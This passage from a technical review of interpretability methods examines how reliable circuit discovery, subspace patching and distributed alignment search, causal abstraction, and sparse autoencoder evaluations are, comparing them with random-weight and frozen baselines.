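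The differences between the circuits had little effect on performance. When the researchers added the connections found for only one kind of word to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy in the largest model improved 97.0% as much on the other kinds of word as on the kind the connections came from. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of input recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

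A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for the original kind of word. It was statistically significant under resampling ablation but not under mean ablation. It almost vanished under zero ablation, but that damaged the larger models so badly that little was left to compare. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In these models the method found circuits that worked differently, so it can detect a real difference.

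They also found a case where the choice between keeping components and keeping connections matters even more than it did for the indirect object circuit. They tested the shared core first by keeping only its own connections, and then by keeping every outgoing connection of any component it used. Accuracy was higher in the second test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In GPT-2, the stricter test, which keeps only the circuit's own connections, had given the higher score, so no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other.

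An extraction algorithm may pick one of many sets of connections that carry out the same mechanism. If so, a published list of connections may be partly arbitrary even if the description of the mechanism is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network perfectly when the researchers swapped its internal activations.

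In those networks, even a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't identify the algorithm. It is less clear whether this is also true of language models, because nobody can list every possible explanation of a model the size of GPT-2. For the indirect object circuit, the altered sentences support the claim that GPT-2 detects the repeated name and copies the other one, but there is no support for the claim that these 26 heads are the only circuit that fits.

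### The case for mean ablation in sparse models

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are small enough to inspect completely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

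The new tests of these circuits also used mean ablation, but with averages taken over all the training data. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences with the same grammar, which preserved everything those sentences had in common. The broader average removes much of that shared information, so a circuit has to include more of the components the task depends on.

Gao and colleagues preferred this to patching between pairs of similar prompts, because patching can miss an essential step. In one task, a program sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to choose the right operation for it. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the program sets its value, then uses the name to look that value up. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the copied name unchanged, and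 a circuit that omitted the copying step would still score well. In early experiments, patching easily produced good scores, but the researchers found the circuits unsatisfying when they examined them.

The inventors of causal scrubbing objected that mean ablation can push a model into states it never normally enters and affect the score unpredictably. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that strange activations should usually hurt performance. Mean ablation would then make a circuit look worse more often than better. This argument is plausible, but they don't support it with a measurement. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final outputs before scoring it, and say it is unclear whether that is legitimate.

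Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits would pass causal scrubbing. They found even the part that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They think some version of causal scrubbing will be necessary for full confidence.

Their best evidence, like that of Wang and colleagues, may be a prediction about new inputs. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute that signal, and the complete model did start leaving out the second bracket when nested lists got long. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may work in a similar way, or long lists may just be hard, in which case the prediction would have come true even if the circuit were wrong.

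## Patching a direction the model does not use

The indirect object circuit identifies which attention heads pass a signal along, but not which pattern in the numbers they output carries it. A single activation often plays several roles, so researchers usually look for a variable along a *direction*, a weighted combination of many activations. In *subspace patching*, they copy only the part of the activations along one or a few directions from one run into another. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the model stores the variable there.

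Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful patch does not prove the model uses the patched direction. The patch can produce exactly the predicted change even when that direction plays no part in the model's normal calculation.

### Training a direction

There are too many possible directions to try by hand, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds one by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reported perfect matches for two simple variables, one for whether two inputs are equal and one for whether one word entails another. The second match proved less impressive because the representation could be broken down into representations of the words themselves. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS so that training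 also determines how many dimensions the variable needs.

For a single direction **v**, scaled to length 1, the patch is

**h**_new = **h**_base + (**v** · **h**_source − **v** · **h**_base) **v**,

where **h**_base is the activations in the run being changed and **h**_source is those in the run that supplies the new value. DAS adjusts **v** until the patched model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. Training judges **v** only by the output, so it can settle on any direction that gets the output right.

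### Two ways to change one number

To illustrate the problem, Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. If the base run's input is 1 and the source run's input is 5, a patch that transfers *x* should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
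|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third unit carries the input to the output, so patching it changes the output as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives the same output, even though the third unit keeps its old value and patching either of the other two units alone has no effect. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The value along it is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the base run, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the scaled direction, which raises each of the first two units by 2. The output includes twice the second unit's value, so it rises by 4.

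The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but changing it never affects the output. The second is *dormant*. It stays constant on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. A patch along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is strongest when the direction contains equal amounts of both.

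One can therefore check a direction by removing its disconnected part and patching again. Removing the first unit from (1, 1, 0) leaves only the second, and patching along the second does nothing.

### The check on GPT-2

In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads mainly send the name movers a position signal, which indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the position signal in the hidden activations of that MLP block, and for another in the *residual stream* just after it. The residual stream is the list of numbers to which every head and block adds its output. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, places and wording.

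The block's last weight matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, and the part of a direction that lies in it is called disconnected. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect where the three main name mover heads attend.

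They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two names' logits are equal on average. They also measured *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, which here is the other name.

| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
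|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction reduced the effect by about 70% for the MLP direction and by less than 10% for the residual-stream direction. Patching the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Because a whole activation comes from a real run, patching it does not activate the dormant dimensions.

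Using more dimensions didn't help. With 100 directions in the MLP block, the reduction was 62%. It fell to 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate directions, which stopped variation in one from activating the other. For the residual stream, the two figures were 190% and 200%.

A null model gives the clearest evidence that the MLP direction is not part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP block with random weights and added the change it caused to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained block did. The random block had learned nothing about names, but it received the position signal from the residual stream, and its output could reach the name movers. The researchers therefore expect a misleading direction in almost any MLP block between two components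 that communicate through the residual stream.

The residual-stream direction has better support. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads are also the only components whose output along the residual-stream direction depends on the order of the names.

### Facts and fact edits

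Makelov and colleagues also studied 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP block so that patching along it would replace one answer with the other, such as "Paris" with "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the entire MLP activation also had almost no effect.

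They then showed that a ROME edit to the weights is nearly equivalent to changing the activations along one direction, at least in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 for every edit. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works even at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, since the edit can switch on a dormant pathway and nearly every MLP block may have one.

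### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped to invent. They argue that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They consider a dormant pathway a real fact about the network and object to calling it an "illusion".

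Their main example is the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. The network has disconnected dimensions besides the first unit; for instance, lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing every such combination from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect, so the check appears to reject the correct direction.

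That result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45 when the patching formula requires 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output to 5, so the correct direction passes. (This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which has rescaling make the loss larger.) But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because the toy model's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, and removing everything disconnected leaves the same vector in both cases. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block outputs 768 numbers and the remaining part of a direction can be nearly dormant.

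It is also unclear which pathway in the toy network is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the axes are rotated, (1, 1, 0) becomes the direction that carries the signal. Calling this direction misleading therefore assumes that the original units are meaningful parts of the network. They consider this assumption reasonable for GPT-2, because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of MLP blocks with those of other components, and the two seem to do different jobs.

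Alternatively, the MLP block may contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely that so many blocks would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weight experiment supports their view, since it produced the same effect without any trained signals.

Wu and colleagues would have treated an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also criticize the use of the logit difference, because a patch can reduce it by about 50% without changing the model's answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is extreme, though. GPT-2's average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name, and halving it would reduce those odds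 to about 5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift is significant for a single component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

Wu and colleagues reran the experiment and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream but 4% in the MLP block. Both teams therefore agree that this block has little to do with the position signal. A researcher who required a high IIA would have reached that conclusion without the new check.

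High accuracy is a weaker safeguard against misleading results in the experiments on facts, where the patches did change the model's answers. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction fits the uninteresting hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer belongs to the source prompt, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism is fair, and it leaves open whether directions trained on many facts would mislead in the same way. Even so, a successful patch doesn't by itself show where the model stores a variable.

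The disagreement later narrowed. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract now attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. Makelov and colleagues had never advised against DAS altogether. They recommend using it on the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch, and checking the result with more than the model's final answers.

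### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Researchers also use these patches to argue that a network implements an entire algorithm. This approach, *causal abstraction*, compares the effect of changing a variable in the algorithm with the effect of changing the corresponding activations in the network. Here, IIA is the share of changes after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in both.

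To find the corresponding activations, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They replace the numbers that represent the algorithm's variable with the values from another input, convert the list back into activations and run the rest of the network. In DAS, the map is linear and amounts to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

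Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. These assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. If every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the inputs involved, carry out the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer.

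The proof doesn't cover networks with random weights, which can't solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With their most complex map, a small random network reached an IIA of over 80%. In trained versions of this network, the intermediate comparisons had seemed easy to find with linear maps in the first layers but not in the third. With a nonlinear map, this difference vanished.

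Their other task was indirect object identification, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The hypothesized algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, but less accurately than with the random models. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

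In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm. One that copied the first input to an intermediate variable stayed at about 50% on the equality task with every type of map. The nonlinear map could fit it almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples, but not on the full training set, so the map was probably too small to achieve the match the theorem allows.

### What restricting the map can fix

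Linear maps gave more believable results on the Pythia models. Their IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. A linear map is too simple to follow an arbitrary algorithm by itself, so the theorem does not apply. But its IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

The restriction to linear maps also assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. Other researchers have found exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If a linear map fails, the network may lack the variable or represent it nonlinearly. Allowing more complex maps brings back the trade-off from probing, which Sutter and colleagues point out was never resolved. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation,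 and otherwise see no principled way to choose a map.

Testing on new inputs can expose some maps that have only memorized their training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the indirect object task, the nonlinear map's IIA was low. A perfect score on the names used in training is therefore weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

Neither safeguard would have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block, because the direction was linear and had its effect on new names and sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways could each produce the behaviour. One such intervention is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch again.

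## Sparse autoencoder features compared with random baselines

Researchers must choose a variable before using distributed alignment search, such as the position of the repeated name, but they don't need to do so with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns thousands of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract these directions, called *features*, from a one-layer transformer. They argued that features are better units of analysis than individual neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

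Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and many came to treat the features as the units a model computes with. They usually cited as evidence that the features reconstructed activations well, were easy to describe and were useful for probing or editing. From 2025 onwards, several teams computed the same scores for models with random weights and for partly random SAEs, and found that they were often nearly as high.

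### Training a sparse autoencoder

SAEs are based on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the active ones. An SAE tries to undo this sum in two steps:

- Encoder: **z** = *f*(*W*_enc **x** + **b**_enc)
- Decoder: **x̂** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_dec

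Here **x** is the list of activations, **z** is a much longer list with one value for each feature, and **x̂** is the reconstruction of **x**. The function *f* sets most of **z** to zero, and each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction. A typical SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 feature values, of which about 160 are above zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

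loss = E[‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*‖**z**‖₁].

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant *λ*. This penalty reduces the number of features the SAE uses at once. Some newer designs limit the number of features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *k* largest values for each token.

This loss doesn't depend on how the model uses its activations. Suppose a model represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), and every red square produces the activations (3, 4). An SAE with both directions needs the values 3 and 4, which add 7*λ* to the loss. An SAE with a single "red square" direction, (0.6, 0.8), needs only the value 5, which adds 5*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the combined feature even if later layers use the two parts separately.

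### Scoring features with a language model

An SAE has too many features for people to examine by hand, so researchers use language models to describe and score them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, write a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
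3. Give a second copy of the language model this description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature.
4. Record how often it correctly predicts whether the feature is active. Guessing would score 0.5.

In a variant called *fuzzing*, the passages contain marked words, and the language model predicts whether those words activate the feature.

These automated interpretability scores can be high even when the description is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word stop" would still score well, because the counterexamples are randomly chosen passages, which seldom contain "stop". EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scores, warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, especially as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

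### The same scores from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores with a null model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using five versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
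- A model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained word vectors left in place.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, and the same was broadly true of reconstruction metrics. The trained version's scores declined in the later layers of the largest model. Features there may be harder to describe because they are more abstract, in which case fuzzing gives lower scores to the features researchers most want to find.

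Bricken and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on a transformer with random weights in 2023. Its features seemed much less interpretable to them than the trained model's, but the automated scores were similar. This was apparently because many of the random model's features were active on only one token, and such features are the easiest to describe and predict.

A random transformer can have single-token features because each word's vector, though random, is the same every time the word appears. An SAE can therefore learn a direction for "Paris". Later layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. If the activations are **x** = *D***s** + noise, where **s** is a sparse list of features, then multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**s** + *W*·noise. The directions change, but the same sparse list still describes the result. The control removes the consistency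 of the word vectors, so two appearances of "Paris" no longer have anything in common.

A random network may also add sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and pure noise through small random networks, and the outputs were easier for an SAE to represent with few features than the inputs were. They leave open which of the two explanations matters more in the Pythia models.

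### Measuring abstractness

To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A feature that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. So training changes the features, but average interpretability scores can fail to show it.

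A feature needs both high entropy and an accurate description to count as evidence of an abstract concept, and even then the description might only capture a group of related words. High entropy alone isn't enough, as the control showed. It had consistently high entropy because its features were unrelated to particular words. Heap and colleagues describe the measure as preliminary.

Single-token features are also common in trained models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models and found that single-token features were concentrated in early layers. A high average score in those layers may provide little evidence of what the model has learned beyond its vocabulary.

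The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, reported that the results held across model sizes and layers. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 limits the finding to "many settings" and attributes it to the metrics.

### Searching for features that are already known

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features each. They counted a true direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

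When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

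In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in 6% of examples and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of directions account for more than half of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without recovering the rest. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence because rarity can't explain the missed directions there.

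Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artifact of the simplified data, because partly random TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on a real language model. But as they themselves argue, the real-data tests don't measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features. TopK also came first on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

### Freezing part of the SAE

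For their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as trained and made the SAE partly random. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** The feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.
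- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder weights are random, so each feature responds to a random combination of activations. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Sparse probing* selects the single feature that best distinguishes two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures that feature's accuracy. *Causal editing* copies selected feature values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

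| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these figures come from different baselines. The probing score of 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The editing score of 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing and 0.88 on interpretability.

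It is also too strong to say that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and tested whether the fully trained SAEs did better than the baselines. The advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the non-significant results don't show that the baselines performed equally well.

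### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

The frozen baselines are far from fully random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still has about 170 million trainable weights. Automated interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a high score for an SAE with a trained encoder and random directions is not evidence that random features look interpretable. The random directions that worked best also came from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they already reflected the directions in which activations vary most.

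The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. Even without such a close match, a decoder direction could still learn to match the feature partially, and usefully so.

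A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum similarity with a new direction from 0.6 to about 0.3. With this limit, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These small declines support the claim that the two scores depend little on the exact directions.

The frozen encoder is the fairest test of interpretability because it makes the pattern of activity nearly random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so this baseline fell well below the trained SAE's average of 0.90. Its features are still computed from a trained language model's activations, and even random combinations of those can reflect some of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues' random transformers remove that source of structure, so the two experiments test different things.

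A separate problem with the causal editing score is that an edit that changes nothing should still get about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts while failing to change the intended one. On the later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52, probably because almost no edits worked. One frozen SAE scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its best feature was no better than guessing. On the middle layer, where editing did work, the method trained a mask to choose which feature values to copy, so the mask may account for some of the success.

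Other researchers have since used random baselines to find scores that do detect learning. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores measuring how well features match human labels dropped sharply in both controls, while an existing score called MS changed little. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, found that trained features had an advantage over random directions. For one task, a sparse probe kept 107 SAE features but 408 random directions. However, about half of those random directions were active on every token, so a sparse random baseline might have been harder to beat.

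### Features for reasoning

A feature's description may also be plausible but wrong. Several studies had identified "reasoning features" by selecting the features whose activity differed most between text containing step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or just to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

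They give a mathematical reason to expect the second. Suppose a reasoning passage produces activations with two parts, each of strength 1. One part is a fixed direction for a cue word, and the other is spread over 100 directions because the same reasoning can take many forms. Each of those 100 directions then has a typical strength of only 0.1. If the SAE already has a feature for every direction, its penalty shrinks each value by *λ*/2 and sets values smaller than that to zero. With *λ* = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the other part keeps only about 1% of its squared strength. This calculation assumes an ideal set of features, so it shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

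For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate features and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. These figures include small effects and count the best result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main results, which cover seven combinations of model and layer, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

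The researchers then had the language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed this test. For each feature, Gemini proposed what it detected, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they should not activate it. Gemini found both kinds of counterexample for every feature, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

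A feature that activates on "We are given" in any context, but not when the same reasoning is worded differently, does not detect reasoning. The total of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and the main experiments had no positive control, such as a feature known to track reasoning, to show that a good feature could pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result also doesn't rule out reasoning that is spread across many features.

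They also amplified three of the candidate features and tested the model on difficult mathematics and science questions. They call the changes minimal in the abstract, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. The features can clearly affect the model's answers, but without a comparison using random directions of the same size, the drop in accuracy is not evidence that they are related to reasoning.

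### SAE probes against simple probes

If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. The paper compared SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe).

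For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, first with only the standard methods available and then with SAE probes added. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. SAE probes brought no overall improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data came from a different distribution.

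A feature that fits its description well in one test may fail in another. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

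An earlier study by an Anthropic team had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. The SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each raw activation. Individual raw activations have no particular meaning, so this was a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using the highest values beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used the last token. When the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

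One SAE feature did help the researchers discover that many sentences labelled as grammatical in a standard dataset were ungrammatical. Logistic regression could also identify such sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably better at judging mislabelled examples, perhaps because it had less freedom to fit the errors.

These results overturn the general claim that SAEs improve probing, at least for the SAEs and tasks tested. They are weaker evidence about what the model represents, because a probe trained on labels can find the best direction for a particular task, while an SAE learns its features without those labels. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage.

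### Replies from defenders

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls the loss of interest in SAEs an overcorrection. agarriga thinks Heap and colleagues' results show mainly that automated interpretability is still poor, and expects better language models to write more specific descriptions. The blogger also points out that researchers can include an SAE's reconstruction error as a separate part of a circuit, which lets them know the features have missed something if the error turns out to matter.

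Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their experiments show that a high interpretability score doesn't prove that training produced a feature, and that good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the right ones. The claim that a model computes with its SAE's features is unsupported. It could be true of some features, but showing this would require evidence that later layers use those particular directions.

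SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of Llama-3-8B in which two SAEs with different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. The 2026 paper attributes part of this instability to a few extremely large activations, which different SAEs reconstruct with different features.

Training SAEs more than once may provide a useful check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights received high interpretability scores, but their features did not recur from one run to the next. In trained models, some features did recur, and groups of features often spanned the same subspace even when the individual features differed. If that holds for larger models, such a group may be a better unit of analysis than a single feature.

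## Rival explanations of networks that learned group multiplication

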